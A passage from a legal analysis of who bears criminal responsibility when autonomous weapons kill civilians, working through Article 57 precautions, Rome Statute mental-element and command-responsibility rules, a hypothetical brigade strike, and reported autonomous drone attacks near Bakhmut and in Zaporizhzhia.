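Article 57 does not specify the rank of the people it binds. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it entered a reservation limiting the duties in the article's second paragraph to "battalion or group commanders and higher echelons". The Swiss worried that the wording would burden junior officers with responsibilities that normally belonged to senior ones. Gaudreau feared that the reservation would greatly narrow the range of people bound by the article. She cites the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, according to which most delegations wanted to include junior commanders, who may have to make very serious decisions about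 civilians in close combat. Switzerland withdrew the reservation on 17 June 2005, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2005).

Even the old Swiss rule would have bound the brigade commander, because a brigade is larger than a battalion. It would probably have excused the captain, since captains usually command companies, which are smaller than battalions. Without the rule, the captain also has duties if choosing when to launch counts as deciding upon the attack, which it probably does.

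The text sets no upper limit on rank either. A general who approves a target class for a whole theatre is helping to plan attacks, though it is less clear how much that general must know about any one road. Quéguiner writes that there are as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain. Intelligence officers answer for unreliable information, while planners answer if they have good information but decide wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Some states at the UN talks prefer that a single commander make the legal judgement. Others accept that several people may share it, as long as it is clear who decides what.

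Article 57 is hard to apply to a developer who writes recognition software years earlier, because the developer is not planning any particular attack. It applies more clearly to a commander who plans an attack using the developer's settings.

### What a reasonable commander must ask

Lawyers judge all these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by what investigators learn later. A commander can therefore make a mistake, even a fatal one, without breaking the law, and even a breach of the law is not necessarily a crime.

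States describe the relevant information in slightly different ways. Britain refers to information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to the commander. Austria's declaration, which Gaudreau quotes, refers to information "actually available" when the commander decided. The British wording fits Article 57 better. The Austrian wording might seem to protect a commander who asked no questions better than one who did, which would conflict with the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. Failing to read a test report is no defence if the commander could have read it.

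The ICRC says users of an autonomous weapon must understand how its sensors work, what its target profile covers, how it may fail, and how it responds to weather, darkness and enemy deception. In the ICRC's view, activating the weapon without knowing what else could trigger a strike is an indiscriminate attack. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) also treats predictability and reliability as conditions of meaningful human control.

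Commanders do not have to test munitions themselves. Quéguiner accepts that planners usually rely on what others report about a target, and they should likewise be able to rely on what engineers report about a weapon. But they need more than a single error rate. The brigade commander needed to know how often the munition had mistaken civilian trucks for armour, whether the tests had used trucks like the ones in that district, and how many civilian trucks to expect on the road during those three hours.

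Suppose the commander asked and was told that the munition wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles in realistic tests, and the latest reconnaissance showed an almost empty road. The commander then acted reasonably on this point, even though people died. If the report described the munition only as "98% accurate", a reasonable commander would have asked what the figure measured. If nobody had tested the munition against civilian trucks, the commander should have found out more before approving the rules, or kept the munitions away from roads civilians were using.

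## When is a commander guilty of a crime for what the weapon did?

Failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime under international law, as Spadaro points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), although the state may have to answer for it. To convict the brigade commander, prosecutors would have to prove a defined war crime and link the commander to it, either through direct criminal liability for the commander's own part or through command responsibility for the crimes of subordinates. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), provides for both.

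Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. Any conclusion about the brigade commander's guilt is therefore a prediction about what a court would decide.

### Committing and ordering

Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others or "through another person". A person can also be guilty of ordering a crime or of helping someone else commit it.

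The brigade commander launched nothing, so the legal basis for the commander's guilt depends partly on what the captain knew. If both knew that the rules' real purpose was to kill civilians, the captain committed the crime and the commander ordered it. If the captain believed the rules were genuine, prosecutors could argue that the commander committed the crime through the captain, which Article 25 allows even if the captain is innocent. A staff officer who drew the area knowing its purpose could be guilty of helping to commit the crime.

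On this view the munition is an instrument, like a rifle. Bo cites another lawyer, Paola Gaeta, who questions whether a strike that results from a system's failure is the commander's act. Her doubt is somewhat persuasive for a freak malfunction, but much less so when the commander expected the error and approved the launch anyway.

### What the commander must have known

Under Article 30, a crime usually requires intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read "will" strictly. In its first trial, which ended in 2012, the court ruled that recklessness, meaning awareness of a risk that the person accepts, is not enough. In 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, it required virtual certainty, meaning that the accused must have found it almost impossible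 to imagine that the consequence would not follow.

The attack on the truck could fit two war crimes: intentionally directing an attack against civilians, or launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. The second crime is narrower than the proportionality rule that binds planners, because the excess must be clear and the commander must know about it. The Rome Statute also limits this crime to international armed conflicts. In 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian commanders and officials over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, and the alleged crimes included this one.

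The Statute contains no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. Even a commander who plainly breaks the rule against such attacks is therefore guilty at the ICC only if the facts also fit one of these two crimes.

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard when it convicted Stanislav Galić in 2003. Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at Sarajevo for almost two years. The trial judges relied on Additional Protocol I, which makes attacks on civilians a grave breach when someone commits them "wilfully". They held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not negligence, so an attacker who accepts the possibility of hitting civilians acts wilfully even without being certain of it. They also held that an indiscriminate attack may count as an attack on civilians. Spadaro notes that the ICRC's commentary on the protocol also reads "wilfully"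 to include recklessness.

*Galić* does not bind the ICC, but it still matters because national courts try many war crimes cases and do not all follow Article 30.

### Four versions of the same strike

Suppose the strike on the truck never changes, and only the commander's knowledge and purpose differ.

| The commander | Under Article 30 | Under the *Galić* standard |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted civilians hit | Guilty | Guilty |
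| Knew that about a third of attacks would hit civilians | Disputed, and acquittal is more likely | Probably guilty |
| Never read the test report that gave this figure | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, unless the ignorance was deliberate |
| Met an error that no test could reveal | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A commander who wants civilians hit might draw the marked area around a road because families are fleeing along it, knowing that the munition confuses their trucks with armour. The written rules would still allow attacks only on armoured vehicles. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes a responsibility gap in which an algorithm carries out the act and no human has the guilty mind that the crime requires. That gap does not arise here, because the commander has the guilty mind and is using the weapon's error to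 hit civilians. Proving this would be difficult, because prosecutors would need messages, witnesses or a marked area that makes no military sense.

The hard case is a commander who knows that about a third of the attacks will hit civilians, as on the busy road in the earlier calculation, where 4 of 13 expected attacks hit civilian vehicles. The commander wants to destroy armour and accepts that civilians will die as a result.

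A commander with a test report and a traffic count can't predict which truck the munitions will hit, but on these figures the chance that they hit at least one is about 98%. That is close to virtual certainty, and Article 30 doesn't require the commander to know who the victims will be. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) therefore goes too far in claiming that once a weapon makes its own targeting decisions in a complex and changing environment, nobody can say that the commander knew a crime would occur.

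Lawyers disagree about whether commanders are guilty of directing an attack against civilians if they only knew that civilians would be killed. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that they are, if they knew the killing would follow in the ordinary course of events. Bo, citing an early ICC decision in the Katanga case, writes that the crime requires direct intent, which means the attacker must be aiming at civilians. On her reading, a commander who only foresaw the deaths is not guilty of this crime.

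Bo's reading seems closer to the text, since "directing" describes what an attacker does, not what results. It also explains why the Statute has a separate crime for excessive harm. But that crime probably would not produce a conviction either. When an armoured force is approaching a river crossing, few judges would be sure that destroying four civilian vehicles along with nine armoured ones was clearly excessive. Lawyers also disagree about commanders who sincerely thought the harm acceptable. The court's Elements of Crimes, which guides judges in applying the Statute, seems to require that the commander personally judged the harm excessive. Read literally, this would favour commanders with a low regard for civilian life, so some lawyers would let judges infer that judgement from what the commander knew.

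The prosecution has a much stronger case under the *Galić* standard, because the commander knew the risk and accepted it, and the attack was probably indiscriminate. Crootof similarly argues in *War Torts* (2016) that a person who deploys an autonomous weapon is liable if she foresaw a reasonable likelihood of civilian harm and used it anyway.

The defence would reply that every weapon has an error rate, and that knowing the rate cannot by itself make a commander a criminal. On the quiet road, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle was about 18%, and a commander who knew that figure also accepted that it might happen. Recklessness therefore has to mean taking an unjustified risk. Judges would have to decide where between 18% and 98% the risk becomes criminal, and the answer would presumably depend on the importance of the target. No court has had to decide this for an autonomous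 weapon.

Suppose the test report was in the commander's inbox, unread. Under Article 30 the commander is not guilty, because the commander did not know what the report contained, even if leaving it unread was careless. The result under *Galić* is probably the same, because a person has to be aware of a risk to accept it, and failing to read a report is ordinarily negligence. Prosecutors would have a case only if the commander suspected what the report contained and left it unread for that reason.

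Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but instead attacks a bus full of civilians. Under *Galić*, it matters a great deal whether the operator, who could have suspended the attack, failed to notice the risk or noticed it and carried on. Under Article 30, this often makes no difference, because noticing a risk is not the same as knowing that harm will follow.

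The law gives commanders an incentive not to read the report, because a commander who reads it and proceeds may be guilty, while one who never opens it probably is not. Lowering the mental standard to recklessness would not remove the problem. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication*, which summarises an earlier article by Bo, even that kind of standard would fail in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because autonomy changes what the people involved can understand about the risk.

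Finally, suppose the staff tested the munition against local trucks, the commander read the results, and the captain launched over a nearly empty road. The truck was carrying steel pipes, which in low sun produced a reading nobody had seen before. No one is guilty of a crime under either standard. Bo quotes a comparable example from the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in which a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it is not a criminal unless he suspected it might fail. Discipline or compensation may still follow, since neither requires a crime.

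The same tests apply to the captain, based on what the captain knew. A captain who saw families on the road and launched anyway could be in a worse legal position than the commander. If the captain saw the families only after the launch, and had a few minutes to recall the munitions before the link dropped, the charge would be a failure to act. The Opinio Juris article describes the criminal law on such failures as an existing gap that autonomous weapons may make worse.

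### Guilt for the crimes of subordinates

Command responsibility seems better suited to a commander who did not bother to find out. Its modern history begins with General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months, Japanese troops massacred civilians in Manila and elsewhere. An American military commission sentenced him to death in December 1945 for failing to control his troops, without direct proof that he had ordered the killings or known about them. His lawyers said the American advance had wrecked his communications. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done everything they could to cut Yamashita off from his troops and had then charged him with losing control of them.

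The brigade commander, whose radio link failed, might make a complaint similar to Yamashita's. It would be weaker because the brigade commander approved rules that let the munitions carry on without a link, while Yamashita did not choose to command troops he couldn't reach.

Later tribunals defined the doctrine more tightly. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets three conditions for holding a military commander responsible, and the first is effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish those subordinates' crimes. Formal rank creates a presumption of control, which the defence can rebut.

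The commander must also have known about the crimes or, in the circumstances, "should have known". ICC judges interpreted "should have known" in 2009 as a duty to find out, so negligence is enough. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals were more lenient, asking whether the commander already had some information that should have alerted them. A test report in the commander's inbox would probably satisfy either standard, even if the commander had not opened it.

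The commander must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them for investigation. Finally, the crimes must have resulted from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, though ICC judges have disagreed about what kind of causal link this requires.

Jean-Pierre Bemba's case suggests how hard it can be to convict a commander who is far away. Bemba led a Congolese armed group, and in 2002 he sent fighters into the Central African Republic to help its president against a rebellion. The fighters murdered, raped and pillaged while Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. ICC judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but in June 2018 the appeals chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered how little a remote commander could do about troops in a foreign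 country. They also held that a commander does not have to take every possible measure, and that judges should not use hindsight to list what else he might have tried.

That reasoning would help the brigade commander with anything that had to happen near the road after the strike, such as collecting evidence. It would help much less with prevention, because the brigade commander could have read a report, shortened the three hours or moved the marked area without leaving headquarters, whereas Bemba had difficulty investigating his troops across a border.

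### Can a munition be a subordinate?

Article 28 fits the commander who never read the report almost perfectly, except that it requires a crime by a subordinate. The captain thought the munitions would attack armour and so lacked the guilty mind, and a munition cannot have one. If there was no crime, the commander is not liable under command responsibility, however negligent the planning was.

Buchan and Tsagourias propose a way round this for autonomous cyber weapons such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site while out of contact with its operators. Other lawyers have applied their argument to autonomous weapons generally.

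They begin by treating the weapon as a subordinate, because a commander can give it orders, restrict its targets and operating time, monitor it and withdraw it. It makes some decisions by itself, but so do soldiers, who are still subordinates because they act within a system of command.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the underlying crime under Article 28 requires only a forbidden act, not a guilty mind behind it. Suppose a soldier with a severe mental impairment kills civilians and the commander, who could have stopped it, does nothing. A court may excuse the soldier but would not excuse the commander. Commanders also have a duty to step in before a crime is complete, and prosecutors do not have to identify each perpetrator by name. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that an unlawful strike by a weapon can count as the underlying crime.

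Both steps rest on the view that the doctrine punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty, a view the Yugoslavia tribunal took in a 2005 judgment. If that is right, it matters less who or what carried out the act.

Their proposal gives sensible results for the brigade. The commander who did not read the report could be convicted, having had reason to know about the risk and the power to change the rules. Buchan and Tsagourias would not accept a lack of technical expertise as an excuse. The commander who faced the undetectable error would not be guilty, having assessed the available information reasonably.

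The legal argument for treating the weapon as a subordinate is less convincing. Spadaro replies that commanders can also redirect, limit and withdraw a helicopter or an artillery battery, and nobody thinks this makes the equipment a subordinate. Subordinates are distinguished by features such as promotion, training and discipline, which make sense only for people. A commander can reprogram a munition but cannot punish it or send it for trial, so part of Article 28 could not apply. She also rejects the comparison with the impaired soldier, because an excuse is for someone who could normally be guilty, and a machine never could be.

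Extending the doctrine to forbidden acts without a guilty mind would also affect human crews. If a tank crew honestly mistakes a truck for enemy armour because the commander carelessly failed to pass on a warning about civilian traffic, the crew has committed no crime. But under Buchan and Tsagourias's reading, the crew has carried out the forbidden act, so the commander could be a war criminal through negligence. Perhaps the law should say so, but that would be a large change with little to do with machines.

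Buchan and Tsagourias alternatively suggest that a weapon might itself have the required knowledge, because it can recognise a circumstance and predict the result of attacking. This would not establish the required knowledge when a munition mistakes a truck for armour. Even if a court credited the munition with knowledge, the munition "knew" that it was attacking armour, and a human soldier with that belief would be innocent.

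The lost link also makes it harder to show that the commander had effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that such control becomes doubtful when a commander cannot communicate with the weapon, and they insist that the duty to control it continues after launch. The 2009 Bemba decision requires effective control at least when the crimes were about to happen, but nobody had it by the time the munition found the truck. A prosecutor would have to argue that control at launch was enough. Buchan and Tsagourias offer some support for this, since they say a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon if it was beyond control, unpredictable or untested.

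As the law stands, Spadaro has the better case. Article 22 of the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy. Lawyers could dispute whether this rule covers Article 28, but the principle behind it counts against treating a munition as a soldier just because the two are alike in some respects. If states want to punish negligent planning, they could create an offence for it.

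The debate is not settled. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. But later in the article he calls the doctrine a key way to hold commanders liable if they deploy a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects.

### The second mistake

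Command responsibility still applies normally between people. If the captain deliberately used the munitions against civilians and the brigade commander learned of it and did nothing, the brigade commander could be guilty under Article 28, and the court would not have to decide whether a munition can count as a subordinate.

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, uses the duties behind the doctrine to define what human control over a weapon should mean. Miller argues that even with soldiers, commanders control the operation as a whole rather than every trigger pull. An autonomous weapon must therefore let commanders understand what it can and can't do, limit at least where and when it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected.

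Miller applies this to a weapon that targets tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. The commander could limit the weapon to quiet roads and hours and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Near a town, a person might have to supervise it. If a higher headquarters supplied a misleading assessment of the weapon's reliability, investigators would look at both that headquarters and the commander who relied on the assessment.

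Miller thinks an error is unforeseeable only the first time it happens. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unknown fault, the commander has probably not broken the law of war. But the commander then has to find out why it went astray, and could be criminally liable for continuing to use the bombs without finding out. Spadaro similarly thinks that a first malfunction puts both operator and superior on notice.

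This is a good rule for running an army, and it means that an unpredictable weapon doesn't give commanders a permanent excuse. But a conviction is harder to get. Suppose investigators find that the munition wrongly flags 2% of civilian trucks, and the captain launches again over the quiet road. The captain now knows there is roughly an 18% chance of hitting at least one. That may be reckless, but it is far from the virtual certainty that Article 30 requires. If the captain has committed no crime, the commander still isn't liable under Article 28. Being on notice therefore does much more to establish guilt under the *Galić* standard than it would at the ICC.

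It is also harder to say what counts as "the first time" for recognition software than for a bomb with a faulty guidance unit. A munition might by mistake strike a truck carrying pipes in March and a bus with a roof rack in June. Whether the second strike was foreseeable depends on whether the two errors had the same cause, and investigators may be unable to tell. Miller acknowledges this and says that commanders who cannot learn the cause would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

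### Are machine mistakes harder to punish than human ones?

Most honest mistakes in war already go unpunished. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, and such mistakes are common. Heller (2023) cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

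Heller therefore thinks critics of autonomous weapons have to show that the accountability gap is larger than the one armies already have with human soldiers, not merely that it exists. He expects machines eventually to misidentify fewer targets, which would leave fewer deaths that nobody answers for. He also argues that the people who program and activate these weapons should make better decisions, because they decide away from the noise, fear and time pressure of combat. Their mistakes would then be harder to excuse than a gunner's, since a planner may have all morning to read a test report and a gunner only two seconds to identify a truck.

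In a 2025 exchange in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, Bo agreed that a gap already exists but did not accept that it is inevitable. She blamed it partly on laws aimed at intended harm and partly on governments' unwillingness to pursue unintended harm. She also doubted that anyone can compare the two gaps cleanly, because armies rarely have good statistics on human targeting errors and because people influence a machine's errors when they choose its training data and target profiles. In the same exchange, Schwarz and Renic questioned whether programming a system whose exact effects nobody can know is the same as deciding in the moment to kill (*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, 2025).

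In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replied that telling a pickup from a tank is the same task for a person as for a machine, and that people are not very good at it. He accepted that a state wanting to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation. His reply focused on accuracy and did not return to the accountability gap.

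The two sides are partly measuring different things. For example, soldiers might make 100 fatal misidentifications, and investigators might find recklessness or a lie in five of them, leading to convictions. Machines doing the same work might make 40, with no convictions. The number of strikes for which nobody is punished, which is what matters to Heller, would fall from 95 to 40. But the share that goes unpunished would rise from 95% to 100%, and the families of those killed by the machines would have no prospect of a trial. If the purpose of accountability is to reduce deaths, Heller's count is the right one. It is less satisfactory for anyone who thinks someone should answer for each death.

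Heller is right that a gap in criminal responsibility is, by itself, a weak argument against these weapons, particularly if they kill fewer civilians. But he assumes the law will stay as it is, while Bo expects courts to rely less on direct intent and more on whether people knew about or could have foreseen a risk, and to pay more attention to failures of supervision. If knowing about a risk were enough for guilt, the commander who expected a third of the attacks to hit civilians could probably be convicted. Convicting the commander who never opened the report would require the law to punish negligence too, which states have mostly been reluctant to do for decisions made in war.

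## Who was responsible in the first reported attacks by drones out of contact with their operators?

After a real strike, unlike in the brigade example, someone has to find out who chose the area or kind of target, who launched the weapon, and what they knew about civilians nearby. For two attacks in Ukraine, most of the available answers come from one side.

### The test near Bakhmut

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) revealed the Bakhmut test on 10 June, about two years after it took place. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company and was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said the test used ten small drones. Futurism's *Dawn's Uncertain Light* reports that Ukrainian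 soldiers launched them. The drones were designed to fly to the front line, circle for about ten minutes and then enter "terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for people to attack.

The drones had no radio link and sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy said that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". Niles recounts in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Kokhanovskyy's company then sent piloted drones to look, and they found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

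On this description, the targeting rules set a place and a time but barely restricted the type of target. The software evidently reacted to people and vehicles, but Kokhanovskyy did not suggest that it could tell a soldier from a farmer. Any protection civilians had came from the choice of area. It is unclear who chose the area, because Kokhanovskyy's "we" could mean his company or the army, and the press accounts name no unit or commander.

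Nobody has published the area's boundary either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drones came down in a field near Bakhmut. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), places the test near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town to the west. Planners could reasonably expect to find only soldiers in a field between two armies, but near a town they would have had to check for civilians, because some residents stay behind in front-line communities. Those who stay are often elderly or unable to move easily, according to ACLED's *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), a bulletin from a group that monitors armed conflicts.

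Even in an area with no civilians, a drone sent to kill everything it finds would also attack soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Nobody knows what the two dead soldiers were doing when the drones struck, and the ten drones might have hit more than those two soldiers and a truck.

Nearly all of this rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. He has a commercial interest in the technology and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). On the other hand, he was describing something his own government says it does not do. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions, and Ukrainian officials told a news conference that humans make the final decision. The test probably happened in some form, but its details are unproven.

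None of the accounts mentions an investigation, which is unsurprising because nobody has alleged that the dead were civilians. But if the ban was already in force in 2024, the officer who approved the test may have broken Ukrainian rules without breaking the law of war, and that would be a matter for military discipline.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Pryamyi's same-day report, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, counted nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

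The New York Times published the main investigation in August. According to The Insider's summary, operators sent the drone to a particular station, but it failed to get round a nearby building and so never reached the propane tanks its software was meant to find.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that no one was steering the drone that killed the three people. It had no antenna and was flying in a group of about six drones, none of which was transmitting. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so experts could open the terrain images it used to navigate and the code showing what it had been trained to attack.

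Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but that does not show who chose the target, since a drone can also use onboard vision to follow a target picked by an operator. The missing antennas are better evidence that no operator was steering. Operators steer some drones in this war through a long fibre-optic cable, which needs no antenna, but investigators would probably have noticed the cable. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

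The reports do not identify the people who programmed and launched the drone. Those people may have chosen the station themselves or received it on a list from a headquarters, so the commander who planned the attack and the officer who launched the drone could be the same person or several ranks apart.

The decision to attack petrol stations probably came from well above the launch crew, although no written order is public. Russian forces had struck Ukrainian petrol stations every day since 17 June, according to Meduza's *Russia is striking Ukrainian gas stations daily* (2026), published four days before the attack. Russia's Defence Ministry claimed some of these strikes and said they were meant to disrupt military logistics. Rybar, a Telegram channel close to the ministry, called them "a deliberate campaign". In June, ACLED had found that the attackers mostly aimed at the stations' liquefied-gas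 units, the parts most likely to explode, and a drone trained to find propane tanks fits that pattern closely.

### What the planners could have known

The people who sent the drone to a city petrol station on a Monday afternoon had strong reason to expect civilians there. Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Now Russia and Ukraine are fighting it out on the gas station* that evacuees and drivers also rest at petrol stations in wartime Ukraine. Russian attacks on five stations in the neighbouring Dnipropetrovsk region on 1 July had already killed a woman and wounded three other people.

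Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor counted 54 strikes aimed at petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, with four people killed and 29 injured. The dead presumably include Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii, since the period covers 6 July. On these figures, any single strike was unlikely to kill, but whoever ordered the whole series could be almost sure that it would hurt civilians, and could expect that some would die.

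Cutting the radio link also took away a warning, because civilians and soldiers near the front carry detectors that pick up a drone's radio signals. Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, reports that three days before the attack Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that detectors no longer helped against the new Molniya drones and said that Russia had begun using the drones on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. By then the people launching the drones could hardly treat each flight as an isolated experiment.

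Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* reports that Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over violations of the laws of war combined with intentional killing. The case may cover all of that day's attacks on the city. Such cases are routine. Ukrinform's *Drone attack on Zaporizhzhia kills two, wounds seven* (2026) reports that Zaporizhzhia prosecutors had also started a war-crime investigation after a drone attack on 22 June. None of the accounts names a suspect in the petrol-station case.

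### Can a petrol station be a military target?

A petrol station, like the hotel discussed earlier, becomes a lawful target only through its use. Beskrestnov says that civilian stations have no connection to military fuel supplies. Viktor Kevliuk, a Ukrainian defence expert, disagrees in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026), saying that Ukrainian troops rely "heavily" on commercial stations behind the front because the army's own depots cannot meet demand. Soldiers use the stations to fuel light vehicles and generators.

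Ukraine has reportedly attacked petrol stations too. Russian media counted 19 hit in the Belgorod region over five days in late July. Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian security officer, defended those strikes, saying that Russian troops fill up there before going to the front.

The Russian ministry's justification is therefore not absurd, but it would have to be true of this particular station. Software that recognises propane tanks cannot establish who buys the fuel, so a person would have had to find that out before launch. Nobody has published evidence that anyone did. Kevliuk himself thinks the Russian campaign is aimed mainly at civilians. ACLED similarly concluded that the June strikes were meant to make it harder for civilians to get fuel.

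Whether the station was a civilian object largely determines what prosecutors would have to prove. If it was, the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at it, even if nobody dies. Prosecutors would have to show that the person who chose the station knew it was civilian, but not that anyone wanted Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii dead. A sincere belief that soldiers refuelled there would be a defence. If the station was a lawful target, the deaths would come under the rule on excessive harm, and a conviction would be much harder to obtain.

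### A narrow target class in a crowded place

Kokhanovskyy's drones apparently had permission to attack anything they found, while the drone sent to Zaporizhzhia was looking for one kind of tank. The Russian rule, as written, was much more restrictive, yet that drone carried explosives into a city. Kokhanovskyy's drones killed only soldiers, if he is right, because their permission applied in a small area at the front.

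The danger came mainly from the choice of target, a propane tank at a petrol station with people nearby, and better recognition software would not have removed it. The drone hit a building instead, which a remotely piloted drone or an ordinary missile can also do. Nothing in the reporting suggests that the Russian software mistook a person for a propane tank. If the drone had flown perfectly, it would have blown up the tank and might have killed more of the people nearby.

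Autonomy still made a difference, because a pilot with a working link might have steered round the building, or seen people and turned away. But having a crew with a camera does not guarantee restraint. In July, Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, posted a video showing off nine strikes on petrol stations in other regions.

### A category instead of a victim

Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the Zaporizhzhia attack to argue that the law cannot deal with such weapons. He asks who intended the three deaths, and points out that the operators had selected a category of target, not a victim. He argues that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Once a drone is out of contact, only what people did before launch can count towards their guilt. But before launch they have taught the software only what propane tanks look like in general, not the particular tank it will attack.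 Nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected. A commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while out of contact is therefore unlikely to face prosecution.

He accepts that such an attack may still breach the duty to verify targets, and acknowledges Schmitt's opposing view that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for what follows. He answers that a law based on individual intent is hard to apply when no person takes part in the final targeting decision.

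The operators reportedly chose a specific petrol station in a city and left the software to find the tank. A court can judge the decision to send an armed drone there, even if the operators didn't know who would be standing nearby. Gunners who shell a headquarters don't know who is inside either, and the law judges them by what they chose to attack and what harm they expected.

Ukrainian prosecutors already pursue people for planning attacks. In February 2026, they named the commander and chief of staff of Russia's Black Sea Fleet as suspects in a July 2023 missile strike on Lviv that killed civilians, because investigators believed the two had planned it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Nine civilians killed in Lviv strike* (2026). Being named a suspect is far from being convicted, and the case did not depend on a weapon choosing its own target, but prosecutors evidently thought they could build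 a case on the planning.

The reply is the better argument for Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's conclusion depends on the killing being unforeseeable, and these deaths were easy to foresee. His argument would be stronger if the operators had released the drone over the city to search for any propane tank, because it might then have attacked one behind a family's house that no planner had considered. Releasing it would still have been a decision, and probably a reckless one, but recklessness is generally not enough for a conviction at the ICC.

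He is also right that it is hard to prove what happened when nobody was watching. Mako likewise points out that operator logs and video may not exist after such an attack. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that the drone's computer survived and was unencrypted. Even so, its code shows what the drone was looking for but doesn't show who approved the flight. If one of the ten drones near Bakhmut had killed a villager, the only evidence might have been chance footage of the body from a later drone.

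Armies could preserve better evidence without restoring the link. The article in The Cipher Brief argues that they should build documentation of intent into these systems from the start. For the Bakhmut test, that would mean keeping the map of the area, the latest intelligence about who was in it, and the name of the officer who approved it. Investigators could then judge the planning even without video of the strikes.

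## How does automated planning spread responsibility until nobody clearly holds it?

An army can record which officer approved a strike, but knowing who approved it explains little if the officer only confirmed what a dozen other people and a database had already put together. Large air campaigns are often planned this way, and decision-support systems now do much of the assembling. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran in 2026, software helped produce the target lists and people approved the strikes, but it is still hard to say who decided that some of those killed should be attacked.

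Responsibility spreads partly because armies divide each targeting decision among many people and ask them to work quickly. Staff may also come to accept whatever the software shows them. When a strike goes wrong, the blame may fall on someone junior who was close to it but had little control over it.

### How a school stayed on a target list

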